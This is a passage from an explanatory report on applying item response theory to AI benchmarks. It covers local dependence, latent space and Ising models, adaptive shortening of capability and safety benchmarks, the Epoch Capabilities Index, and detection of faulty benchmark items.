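*Multidimensional latent space item response models* emphasises that a leftover correlation always depends on the model fitted. HarmBench's copyright items would show many positive residual correlations in a model with a single refusal ability, and most of these should disappear once the copyright items have their own ability. So a large Q3 shows that the fitted abilities don't explain the correlation between two items, but the cause could be a shared passage or an ability missing from the model.

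### One item entered twice

The most extreme case of local dependence is an item that appears in a benchmark twice. Suppose a test has 20 items with discrimination 1, and a system has an even chance of passing each one. The total information is 20 × 0.25 = 5, so the standard error of the system's estimated ability is 0.45. If every item is then entered a second time and the system repeats its answers, the maximum-likelihood estimate and its true error stay the same, but the standard error calculated from 40 items falls to 0.32. A nominal 95% interval would then contain the true ability only about 83% of the time.

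Copying one of the 20 items makes the estimate slightly worse, because that item is counted twice. The true standard error rises from 0.447 to 0.457, but the formula's value falls to 0.436.

Items that share a passage or template are usually less alike than this. The formula for the effective number of related systems also works for related items. If 100 similar items come in groups of five with a residual correlation of 0.2 within each group, they give about as much information as 100/(1 + 4 × 0.2) = 56 independent items, and the true standard error is 1.34 times the reported one.

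Copies also inflate discriminations, as the near-identical attacks did in the earlier four-item test. If two items in a three-item test are exact copies, the 2PL can reproduce their perfect agreement only with infinite discriminations, and high ability then means little more than passing the copied item. Adding more items reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In the social support study, one question in the three-question block had an estimated discrimination of 17.55, with a standard error of 8.95, which the study attributes to local dependence.

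### Placing systems and items on a map

Evaluators can remove an exact copy, but they often don't know in advance which items belong together. Jeon, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *A network approach to item response data*, proposed a model that looks for such groups without being told where they are. Their starting point was that equally able people don't always have the same chance of passing equally difficult items. The latent space item response model gives each system a position $z_i$ and each item a position $w_j$ on a map, usually with two dimensions, and subtracts the distance between them from the Rasch log-odds:

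$$\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}}=\theta_i-b_j-\lVert z_i-w_j\rVert.$$

Suppose $\theta_i-b_j$ is 1.5 for two items, one at a distance of 0.5 from the system and the other at 2. The system has a 73% chance of passing the near item and a 38% chance of passing the far one. Another system on the opposite side of the map could have these chances reversed. This reversal can't happen under the Rasch model, or the 2PL with positive discriminations, because the abler of two systems has the better chance on every item.

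Items are close together on the map when the same systems do unexpectedly well or badly on them. Only the distances between items matter, and rotating, reflecting or shifting the whole map doesn't change them, so the axes have no meaning of their own.

The map is closely related to multidimensional IRT. The two would be the same if the model subtracted the squared distance, because $\lVert z-w\rVert^2=\lVert z\rVert^2+\lVert w\rVert^2-2z^\top w$. Ability and difficulty can absorb the first two terms, and the last multiplies system positions by item positions, just as multidimensional IRT multiplies abilities by discriminations. The match isn't exact with the ordinary distance, but a tidy map is still poor evidence against extra abilities. The number of dimensions is also uncertain. *Regularized Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Latent Space Item Response Models* reanalysed one of Jeon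 and colleagues' datasets with a faster method and found positions that agreed almost perfectly with the original ones, but which version of the model came out best depended on the cross-validation measure.

### The correct answer as a hidden grouping

In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fitted this model to the results of 1,348 systems on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard. In several tasks, the items formed groups according to their correct answers. In the navigation task, for example, systems must decide whether a series of moves leads back to the start. The 145 items with the answer "No" are in one part of the map and the 105 with the answer "Yes" are in another.

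The Web of Lies task shows why this happens. It asks whether a person is telling the truth, given what others say about them. BgGPT passed all 122 items whose answer is "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer is "No", while Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. The records contain only passes and fails, but this is what we would see if BgGPT always answered "Yes" and Hebrew-Gemma always answered "No". From their accuracies alone, 49% and 51%, the two systems would look similarly mediocre.

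To measure the grouping, Luo and colleagues found each item's ten nearest neighbours within its task and counted how many shared its correct answer. They rescaled the result so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 means all neighbours match. They then added a term to the model for each system's tendency to do better or worse on items with a particular correct answer, first with one effect per answer across all tasks and then with separate effects for each task.

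| Correct answers | Items | Original map | With answer effects | With answer effects by task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or No | 937 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| True or False | 250 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Valid or Invalid | 250 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Letters | 4,074 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Numbers | 250 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The answer effects account for most of the grouping, except among the letter items, where the pattern seems to differ from task to task.

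A separate experiment tested whether the scoring method contributes to the grouping, using 18 open-weight systems and 2,399 items from BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR. Under label scoring, the system's answer is the label, such as "(B)", to which it assigns the highest probability as the next text. Text scoring instead uses the most probable full option, such as "bottlenose dolphin". With an identical prompt, the grouping was 0.091 higher under label scoring than under text scoring (95% interval 0.053 to 0.134). Printing the labels while still scoring the text did not increase it.

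The direction of this result is believable, but its size is uncertain. Leaving out one very small system reduces the increase from 0.091 to 0.063, and the intervals don't include uncertainty in the maps, which are based on only 18 systems. The study also scored text by adding up log-probabilities without correcting for length, which tends to favour short options.

A preference for certain letters doesn't explain everything. When the researchers reassigned the letters but left the options in place, the systems kept the same option 57% of the time and the same letter only 19% of the time. Because each option also kept its position in the list, some of that 57% may be a preference for position.

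Luo and colleagues tested whether the map captures anything beyond tasks and correct answers by hiding about a tenth of the answers given by a different cohort of 100 systems. The baseline gave each system a separate effect for every combination of task and correct answer. Adding the map reduced the log-loss from 0.354 to 0.332, which raises the typical probability given to the actual outcome from 70% to 72%. The improvement appeared in all ten splits, though the splits overlap. The hidden answers came from systems and items already on the map, so the result doesn't show how well the map would work for a new system.

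### Two ranks that moved hundreds of places

In the study, a fine-tune of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini passed 3,253 items and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B passed 3,239, but on 2,158 items only one of the two was right. When Luo and colleagues removed the estimated answer effects from the scores, the Phi model fell from 396th to 814th and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th.

The size of the move depends on a convention, so it does not establish that DeepSeek is much the better system and that its answer habits had hidden this. Adding 1 to all of a system's answer effects and subtracting 1 from its $\theta_i$ changes no probability, so the analyst has to choose a zero point for the effects. Luo and colleagues made each system's effects average to zero across 41 equally weighted answer categories. Seventeen of those categories are the numbers in a single counting task, which therefore gets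 41% of the weight although it has 4% of the items. DeepSeek is much better than Phi at that task (61% against 39%).

If Luo and colleagues had weighted the categories by their number of items, the average answer effect would have been zero for every system, and removing it would not have changed any ranks. The new ranking counts every answer category equally, which someone might want, but it does not remove answer bias. With separate effects for each task, the two systems rank 615th and 229th instead. In the 17-system version of the scoring experiment, removing label effects also lowered the correlation between the label-scored and text-scored rankings from 0.98 to 0.88. Luo and colleagues say that a preferred ranking needs a stated purpose.

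The ability parameter $\theta$ from the model with answer effects also needs care, because reporting it as ability would be very misleading. It is −0.6 for Phi and 3.9 for DeepSeek, although they passed almost the same number of items. DeepSeek is farther from the average item than Phi is (4.8 against 2.7), and its higher $\theta$ partly offsets that distance.

### A map or a network?

A latent space model and an Ising network can both be fitted to the same table of passes and fails. *Network Approaches to Binary Assessment Data* (2025) compares them on psychological assessments of people. The Ising results depended on the choice of penalty, which in turn depended on a guess about how dense the true network was. The latent space model recovered the dependencies between items in both sparse and dense networks. It also showed how individual people related to individual symptoms, which an Ising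 network can't do.

The models also represent a chain of three items differently. An Ising network has no edge between the two end items, but on the map they can't be far apart if both are close to the middle one.

The map needs far fewer parameters than an Ising model. For the BIG-Bench Hard data, a two-dimensional map with abilities and difficulties has about 21,000 parameters, or one for every 364 answers. An Ising model of the same items would have 16.6 million, more than twice the number of answers. *A Recent Development of a Network Approach to Assessment Data* suggests an intermediate model, which drops $\theta$ from the latent space model so that the item term acts like a threshold and the distances act like edges. A general ability might then appear as a dense cluster of items.

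### One ability plus a few links

Another approach is to keep the ability and add edges only where it fails. Chen, Li and colleagues (2016), in *A Fused Latent and Graphical Model for Multivariate Binary Data*, combine multidimensional IRT with an Ising network in this way. With one ability, the log-odds that a system passes item $j$, given its ability and its other answers, are

$$a_j\theta+\tau_j+\sum_{k\neq j}\omega_{jk}x_k.$$

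The model reduces to the 2PL when every edge is zero and to an Ising model when every $a_j$ is zero. Suppose two items share a passage and have an edge of 2 between them. If a system's log-odds of passing one item are −1 when it fails the other, they are 1 when it passes the other, so its chance of passing rises from 27% to 73% with no change in ability.

When ability is integrated out, as in the equivalence between the two families, the total link between items $j$ and $k$ is $a_ja_k+\omega_{jk}$, where the first term comes from ability and the second is the leftover edge. The data determine only this sum, so they can't show how much of a link is due to ability. In a three-item test where every total is 1, the discriminations could all be 1 with no leftover edges, or they could all be 0.71 with leftover edges of 0.5. Chen and colleagues separate the two parts by assuming that there are few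 abilities and few leftover edges. They maximise the pseudo-likelihood with one penalty on the number of abilities and another on the edges, and tested the method on a personality questionnaire.

These assumptions suit a benchmark with a handful of near-duplicate pairs. They work less well for a passage with 20 questions, which could need 190 edges, one for each pair. An extra ability that affects only those questions would need just 20 discriminations, so the penalties may well lead the fitted model to represent the passage as an ability. This hardly matters for predicting answers, but somebody who interprets the abilities as skills would mistake the effect of a shared passage for a skill.

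*Beyond Local Independence* (2026) makes a similar change to latent class models, which sort test-takers into a few types instead of placing them on a scale. It allows structured links between items within each type. Such a model could suit safety tests on a group of AI systems when only some have had safety training.

### Ising models of AI judges

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, fit Ising models to the verdicts of language models that judge other systems' work. They treat each judge as a node in the network and each judged text as a row of data. They aim to infer the correct verdict on each text from the judges' votes, without any known correct verdicts to learn from.

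Majority voting works best when judges make mistakes independently. If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. If two of them always vote alike, those two decide every case, and the majority is right only 80% of the time. Language models may share training data and blind spots, so their agreement can be much weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems.

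The model fits separate thresholds for texts whose correct verdict is yes and texts whose correct verdict is no. In the simpler version, both kinds of text share the same edges. The edges then cancel when we compare the two possible verdicts, leaving a weighted vote, though they still affect the estimated weights. In the fuller version, the edges also differ, so the pattern of agreement is evidence about the correct verdict. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that using this evidence can greatly improve accuracy. In their artificial example, every judge votes yes half the time regardless of the correct verdict, but the judges agree strongly only when it is yes. Methods that assume independent judges get no information from these votes, while a method that uses agreement becomes almost perfect as the number of judges grows.

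They tested the models with six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, which judged whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic and whether a summary is accurate.

| Method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted majority | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Ising, shared edges | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Ising, separate edges | 90% | 79% | 68% |

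These gains are solid, but the comparison doesn't show whether any of the combinations beats the best single judge. The edges may also reflect the texts more than the judges. If every judge misses the coded language in some toxic comments, their errors will be correlated even if they have nothing else in common.

Estimation is easy here because there are few judges and many texts, whereas a benchmark has many items and few models. The fuller version has 43 parameters for six judges, and the relevance data contain 15,000 votes on 2,500 texts. The normalising constant has only 64 terms.

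### What an Ising model of benchmark items would need

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an Ising model fitted to benchmark items. Fitting one to a full benchmark would require strong restrictions on the edges, but a small study would be feasible. By the rule of thumb of three test-takers per parameter, the 1,348 systems in the BIG-Bench Hard data are enough for 29 items, and the 81 systems in the HarmBench audit are enough for six.

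Twenty items would be a sensible number. The model would then have 210 parameters and need about 630 systems, or considerably more if many of the systems are related. *Correcting for selection bias after conditioning on a sum score* notes that common R software often can't handle more than 20 nodes when it uses the full likelihood, which is generally more accurate than separate regressions. Every system would also have to answer every item, because the Ising model can't handle the missing responses in incomplete test designs, as *Network psychometrics in educational practice* by Marsman, Tanis and colleagues points out.

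The choice of items matters more than their number. Researchers could include a few pairs with known links, such as a question and its paraphrase, two questions about one passage, and two unrelated questions with the same correct answer. A method that misses the paraphrases can't be trusted to find subtler links. They could then fit a 2PL, an Ising model and a hybrid to the same answers, and compare how well each predicts the answers of system families left out of the fit. If the hybrid finds the known pairs and predicts as well as the Ising model, the Ising model's other edges probably reflect only ability.

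## How few questions are enough, and can different tests share one scale?

After fitting an item response model to a cohort's responses on a benchmark, analysts can reuse the estimated item difficulties and discriminations to test later systems. A collection of items with known parameters is called an item bank. Under local independence, the likelihood is a product with one factor per item, so the factors for items a system didn't take can be left out. Any selection of items from the bank therefore gives an ability estimate on the same scale.

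Suppose system X takes four Rasch items with difficulty −1 and passes three, while system Y takes four with difficulty 1 and passes two. The maximum-likelihood abilities are −1 + ln 3 = 0.1 for X and 1 for Y, so Y comes out ahead although its accuracy is 50% against 75%. (Four items each are too few to be confident about this order. The gap of 0.9 has a standard error of about 1.5.)

### What the comparison assumes

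The item parameters must fit the new system as well as they fit the cohort. If X had seen its four items during training, they would be easier for X than for the cohort, and its estimated ability would be too high. The items must also measure the same ability. An evaluator can compare a system that took only mathematics items with one that took only coding items only if a single ability accounts for performance on both. A different prompt, scaffold or judge can also change an item's difficulty, so new systems should take the items under the same conditions as the cohort.

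Two banks fitted to different cohorts don't share a scale, because each fit has its own zero point and unit. To link them, analysts need some items or systems that appear in both. Suppose three shared Rasch items have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 in the old bank and −2, −1 and 0 in the new one. Adding 1 to every difficulty and ability in the new bank puts it on the old scale. But if the hardest shared item had leaked, its new difficulty might be −1.5 instead of 0. The three shifts would then be 1, 1 and 2.5, and using their average of 1.5 would overstate the ability of every system in the new cohort by 0.5. Analysts therefore check whether the shared items give similar shifts, and drop any that don't.

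### Adaptive testing step by step

With a fitted bank, an evaluator can choose each item in light of the answers so far:

1. Start with an estimate of the system's ability, usually the cohort average of 0.
2. Find the unused item with the most Fisher information at that estimate, which tends to be a steep item with a difficulty near the estimate.
3. Give the system that item and score the answer.
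4. Update the estimate using all the answers so far.
5. Stop if the standard error is small enough or the system has taken a set number of items. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The table shows three rounds for an example bank of five items, with discriminations of 1, 1.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 and difficulties of −1, 0, 1, 1.5 and 0.5. The prior is standard normal, and the estimate is the peak of the posterior.

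| Round | Item chosen | Its information | Answer | New ability estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | Item 2 | 0.56 | Pass | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Item 3 | 0.78 | Pass | 1.12 | 0.66 |
| 3 | Item 4 | 0.52 | Fail | 0.93 | 0.60 |

Item 3 is the steepest in the bank, but at the start it gives less information than item 2 (0.42 against 0.56) because it is too hard for an average system. After one pass, item 3 becomes the best choice. The system never takes item 1, which it would almost certainly pass.

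To bring the standard error down to 0.3, the evaluator needs about 10 units of information. If every item's difficulty matched the system's ability exactly, this would take 10 items with a discrimination of 2, or 40 items with a discrimination of 1. Very short tests are therefore possible only if the bank has enough highly discriminating items with difficulties close to the system's ability.

Picking the most informative items also tends to pick items whose discrimination was overestimated. In the earlier split-half check, the steepest AdvBench items kept only 28% of their fitted discrimination in the other half of the cohort. Peak information is proportional to the square of discrimination, so the first fit would overstate these items' peak information by a factor of about 13. With the study's priors, the factor would still be about 2. An evaluator who stops when the calculated standard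 error reaches a target would therefore stop too early. Giving a fixed number of items and comparing the results with those of the full benchmark avoids this problem.

### Shortening capability benchmarks

Two early methods, tinyBenchmarks (2024) and metabench (2025), cut capability leaderboards to 1–3% of their items, according to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. tinyBenchmarks groups similar items, keeps a representative of each group and uses an IRT model to estimate the full score. metabench keeps the most informative items. Both give every system the same short test. In 2025, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues introduced Fluid Benchmarking, which applies the adaptive procedure above to language models.

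Studies like these usually compare a short test with the benchmark that supplied its items. That comparison is a little generous, because the error has to reach zero once the short test includes every item. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) tried the harder problem of predicting a system's scores on tasks from which they had taken no items. They ran 65 systems on 109,564 items from 163 tasks, a dataset they call WILD. They repeatedly fitted their model to 55 of the systems and tested it on the other ten. The model gives each system a general ability and three further ones, and selects the items expected to most reduce the uncertainty of its predictions.

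After 16 adaptively chosen items, the predictions for 112 held-out tasks were wrong by less than 7 percentage points on average. After 128 items the error was between 5 and 6 points, so most of the improvement came from the first 16. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, because each task's actual score comes from only 128 answers. For a system with a true pass rate of 70%, random variation in those answers could account for up to about 3 points of the error.

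Random selection did clearly worse, needing nearly 400,000 tokens (the units of text that systems read and write) to bring the error below 7 points, while the most efficient informed method needed 22,000. With about 64 items or more, the other ways of choosing items, such as clustering them or spreading them evenly across tasks, were no better than random selection. With 1,024 items, a simple regression from the observed answers to each task's average was more accurate than the IRT model on fixed tests, although the regression does not estimate abilities and must be retrained for each task.

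The held-out tasks were new only to the ten test systems. The other 55 systems had already answered them, so the item parameters were known, and the method used those parameters to choose its 16 items. So the result doesn't show that 16 items can predict scores on a benchmark nobody has run yet. The main analysis also left out reasoning systems, which work through a problem at length before answering and are the systems evaluators now most need to test. Krumdick and colleagues report only preliminary signs that the method works for these systems too.

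The number of items can be a poor measure of cost. For GPT-4o, an average item from a task about faulty tables costs 60 times as much as a question about world religions. Krumdick and colleagues chose items by their information per expected token, which cut the tokens needed to reach a 7-point error by 85%, from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing the cheapest items didn't work.

### Shortening safety benchmarks

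Spagliardi and colleagues applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks. They estimated the item parameters from all but ten systems, gave those ten a short test, and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking on the full benchmark. They repeated this with 70 to 100 random splits. The table gives the average rank correlations at the test length where adaptive testing first reached 0.90 or, if it never did, at the largest number of items they tried. The last two columns are for randomly chosen items, with the systems ranked either by plain average or by estimated ability.

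| Benchmark | All items | Items given | Adaptive | Random, plain average | Random, estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| WMDP, biology part | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

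Adaptive testing did much better than random item selection on three benchmarks and slightly better on WMDP. The two did equally well on HarmBench, and random selection did far better on SafetyBench. With random items, the plain average ranks systems at least about as well as estimated ability does (last two columns). The advantage on the first four benchmarks therefore comes from choosing good items, and estimating ability adds little.

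The headline saving of 99.9% comes from using only six AIR-Bench items, but a rank correlation of 0.90 is a modest standard for ten systems. Swapping first place with second, third with fourth, and so on would still give a correlation of 0.94. Six items may be enough to tell weak systems from strong ones, but not to rank two closely matched systems. With 38 items, adaptive testing reached 0.94 on this benchmark and random selection reached 0.93.

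Adaptive testing can fail, as it did on SafetyBench. Its correlation was about 0.71 after 19 items, against 0.46 for random selection, but was no higher after 68. Only 29 systems had taken the benchmark, and each fit used just 19 of them to estimate the parameters of over 11,000 items. Fixed tests that had to include items from every range of difficulty reached 0.84, also with 68 items. The methods without this requirement probably concentrated on items that looked steep but didn't represent the whole benchmark.

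*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found a similar pattern in a larger cohort. It measured the error in estimating each system's full score from a short test, using the same method to convert adaptive and random results to full scores. With about ten items, adaptive testing had 18–34% less error than random selection on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. With 25 items the advantage was 4–21%, and with 50 items random selection matched or beat adaptive testing on five of the eight benchmarks. On a combined score for the whole suite, adaptive testing had 22% less error at 25 items, and random selection needed about 55 items to match that. Beyond 100 items there was no clear difference.

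Fixed tests are simpler because every system takes the same items. The study built one 25-item test for each of its three factors. The error was lower than with random items for refusal strictness (0.047 against 0.062) and truthfulness (0.041 against 0.048), but barely lower for contextual harm (0.065 against 0.067).

Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that random selection catches up as samples grow because a benchmark has only a few highly discriminating items, and a larger random sample will include some of them. The choice of target probably matters too, because a full-benchmark score is an average over all the items, and a random sample's average is an unbiased estimate of it. If a system passes 70% of a large benchmark, the standard error of that estimate is 14 percentage points with 10 items, 6 with 50 and 5 with 100. Specially chosen items give a good estimate of ability, but the full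 score also depends on peculiarities of the items they leave out, so some error remains. An evaluator who can run 100 items per benchmark may therefore do almost as well with a random sample, which needs no calibration.

How benchmarks are combined can matter more than how items are selected. When *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* combined all eight benchmarks without reversing OR-Bench-Hard, 25 random items reproduced the ranking with a correlation of 0.65. Reversing that benchmark raised the correlation to 0.82, a bigger gain than any of the selection methods provided. But reversing it also changed the ranking being reproduced, so the gain doesn't show that random items became better at measuring the same thing. The new composite is easier to estimate because more of its benchmarks rise and fall together.

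### When items get old

As systems improve, an item bank becomes less useful, because items give little information about systems far above their difficulty. Ten items with a discrimination of 2 and difficulties near 0 could measure an average system in the old cohort well, but measuring a system three units higher equally well would take about 1,000 such items. Adaptive testing can't help if the bank has no harder items.

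This is already happening on some safety tests. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of the 77 systems in the June study scored above 95%. Spagliardi and colleagues argue that estimated ability still separates them, since systems scoring 95.7% and 99.9% can differ by nearly five units of ability. But on 1,000 items, those scores mean 43 failures and 1 failure, so the plain average separates the systems too. Converting the averages to log-odds gives a gap of 3.8, because the logistic scale stretches the top of the range without adding information.

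None of these shortening studies tested whether items chosen on old systems work on new ones. They all divided their systems at random, so systems from the same period, and often the same family, appeared in both groups. A more realistic test would be to fit the bank to systems released before a certain date and try it on later ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* acknowledges that its items may not stay informative for future systems.

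Evaluators can keep an item bank current by adding harder items and giving some systems both old and new ones, so that the shared items link the two sets. Hardly any existing system can pass the hardest new items, so there are few correct answers to calibrate them with. Predicting an item's difficulty from its text could provide a starting value. Developers can also easily train on a published 25-item test, deliberately or by accident. Drawing each test from a large private bank reduces this risk.

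### Linking whole benchmarks

Analysts can also link benchmarks when they have only the average scores. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the original method, with funding from Google DeepMind. They treat each benchmark as though it were one long item with a score between 0 and 1. The expected score of system $i$ on benchmark $b$ is

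$$\mu_{ib}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_i-D_b)}}.$$

This is the 2PL curve, with $C_i$ for the system's capability, $D_b$ for the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ for its slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so a system has to gain about 35 points of capability to raise its score from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and the same improvement takes about 13 points. ARC-AGI therefore separates systems near its difficulty more sharply, but over a narrower range.

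Systems that took more than one benchmark link the benchmarks together. Suppose an old and a new benchmark both have a slope of 0.1, and system P scores 80% on the old one and 20% on the new one. P's capability is 13.9 points above the old benchmark's difficulty and 13.9 below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 27.7 points harder. If system R scores 50% on the old benchmark and system Q scores 50% on the new one, Q is 27.7 points ahead of R, although they have no test in common. This estimate depends entirely on P's scores. If P's developer had trained it for the old benchmark and raised its score there to 95%, the calculated gap between Q and R would be 43 points. Such errors do less damage when many systems have taken more than one benchmark. The original dataset had 1,324 scores for 179 systems and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

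The zero point and unit of the scale are arbitrary, as in any IRT model. The 2025 paper fixed them by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to 130 and GPT-5's to 150. Those two scores therefore have no uncertainty, and the interval for every other system describes its position relative to them.

The paper fitted the scores by least squares. Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian version, which *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents as a better basis for estimating uncertainty. The Bayesian version assumes that scores scatter around the curve, with a different amount of noise for each benchmark, and gives each system a 90% interval. A system qualifies only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90% after normalisation, because scores near either end give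 little information about capability. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks in the index.

### Current scores and what they depend on

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174 in November 2026. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, which show differences that a single overall score can hide. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra scored 170 in mathematics, meaning that it did as well there as a system with an overall score of 170 would be expected to do. In software engineering, though, Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167, so the overall ranking would mislead someone choosing between them for writing code.

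*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index (2026)* replaces the single capability with four and adds human test-takers to the data. It predicted left-out scores far better than a one-dimensional version (by about 1,000 units of log-likelihood, with an error of 33). Some of this advantage probably comes from the human test-takers, who tend to find visual puzzles easy and graduate science questions hard, the reverse of many AI systems, so one dimension could still be enough for comparing AI systems with each other. The larger model is difficult to fit because only 6% of the possible scores were available. It gave consistent axes only with the added assumptions that experts are at least as good as average people at every skill and that new releases in a family tend to improve, whereas the ECI needs no assumption about release dates.

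The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves and entering both would effectively double its weight, even though the answers would be the same. A model of individual items, such as BenchMIRT, doesn't have this problem, but many developers publish only averages. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only the results that flatter their systems or train for particular benchmarks, and it adds its own tests and independent leaderboards to limit the bias.

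Scores are least certain for the strongest systems. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes its own version of the ECI, which covers about 300 systems and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Most of those benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score had a wide margin of error. When every system scores near zero on a new benchmark, the fit can't estimate the benchmark's difficulty well, and Ho and colleagues think the estimate tends to be too high.

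These uncertainties matter most when people use the index to judge whether progress is speeding up. Anthropic compared the slope of its capability trend before and after a chosen date and found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the date. It named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, their method still detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, so they recommend using it only to decide when to investigate further.

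The shape of a trend also depends on the scale. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, objects that modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals, as they do for IQ. Gaining ten ECI points multiplies a system's odds on a given benchmark by the same factor anywhere on the scale, but this follows from choosing a logistic curve. Another curve could keep the systems in the same order while stretching the top of the scale, and a straight trend would then bend upwards. Comparing ECI with an outside measure helps a little. In the 2025 paper, capability explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of time horizons, while GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, explained 75% on its own. But time horizons have their own scale, and doubling the task length needn't be the same improvement at one minute as at one month.

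## Can a fitted model flag faulty questions and unusual behaviour?

A fitted item response model assigns a probability to every answer in the response matrix, so analysts can search for answers that should be rare. Many such answers to one item suggest that the item is faulty, and many from one system suggest that the system behaved unusually. Harmless causes can produce the same patterns, so analysts still have to investigate what happened.

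### What a wrong answer key does to an item's curve

Suppose a weak system can work out the answer to a four-option question 10% of the time, a strong system can do so 90% of the time, and both otherwise pick an option at random. If the answer key is right, the weak system passes 32.5% of the time (10% plus a quarter of the remaining 90%) and the strong one 92.5%. If the key names a wrong option, a system can pass only by picking that option at random. The weak system picks at random more often, so it passes more often, and the fitted discrimination is negative.

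An ambiguous question flattens the curve instead. If two options are equally defensible and the answer key accepts only one, a system that understands the question passes only half the time. The last column gives the slope of the log-odds between the two systems, assuming their abilities are two units apart.

| Item | Weak system passes | Strong system passes | Implied discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
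| Sound | 32.5% | 92.5% | 1.6 |
| Two defensible answers | 27.5% | 47.5% | 0.4 |
| Wrong key | 22.5% | 2.5% | −1.2 |

A marking fault, such as the GSM8K rule that rejects "$7.00", flattens a question's curve if the way a system writes numbers has nothing to do with its ability. If stronger systems use the rejected form more often, the curve may slope downwards.

### What experts found in nine benchmarks

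If one ability explains performance on a benchmark and the chance of passing every item rises with it, no two items should correlate negatively. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used this to check nine benchmarks, with answers from 40 to 91 systems on each. They averaged each item's correlations with all the others and gave experts the 50 most suspicious items from each benchmark to review. They derive the check from the Rasch model, but it also works for the 2PL with positive discriminations, because the chance of passing still rises with ability.

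On the benchmark where the method did best, the experts confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 flagged items (84%). Some of the faults were plain errors. In one econometrics question, the answer key defined a parsimonious model as one with too many variables. In a Thai exam question, the software that read the scanned page had turned the numeral seven into a three, which removed the correct option.

One faulty item in the safety benchmark AIR-Bench was a request, in heavy slang, for a story that stereotyped a woman, whom it called a "bird". Systems that missed the slang wrote about actual birds and did better than systems that understood the request.

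We also need to know how many faults a random sample would contain. An earlier revision of GSM8K found 88 faulty questions out of 997, but that count didn't cover marking faults. Truong and colleagues included them and found that about 30 of the first 100 questions were faulty, 28 of them because of the marking. Fifty random GSM8K questions would therefore contain about 15 faulty ones, so a high share of confirmed flags is less impressive on this benchmark than on a cleaner one.

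They also asked OpenAI's o1 to review those 100 questions and report that it identified faulty ones with 98% precision, meaning that 98% of the questions it called faulty were faulty. A single review can't have that precision when only 30 questions are faulty, because precision would be 100% with no false alarms and at most 97% with one. The figure may instead be the share of all 100 questions that o1 classified correctly. Either result would be good, but nearly all the faults in this benchmark were of one kind.

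### A larger audit, checked mostly by another AI system

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) uses 114 systems and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. In most items, a system chooses the best of several responses to a prompt, and the answer key records the choice the benchmark's makers consider right.

Faulty items can distort the ability estimates used to judge those same items. Land and Bikel therefore estimated abilities only from the 16,300 items on which better systems clearly tended to do better, and then held those estimates fixed. For every item that remained after filtering, they fitted one curve in which the chance of a correct answer rises to 100% at high ability and another in which it falls to 0%. They flagged the 874 items, out of 19,164, for which the falling curve fitted better.

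GPT-5.4 then compared the arguments for and against each answer key. It judged the key wrong or debatable for 81% of the flagged items and 3% of the others. Among the 200 most suspicious items, it judged the key wrong for 95% of those that weren't debatable.

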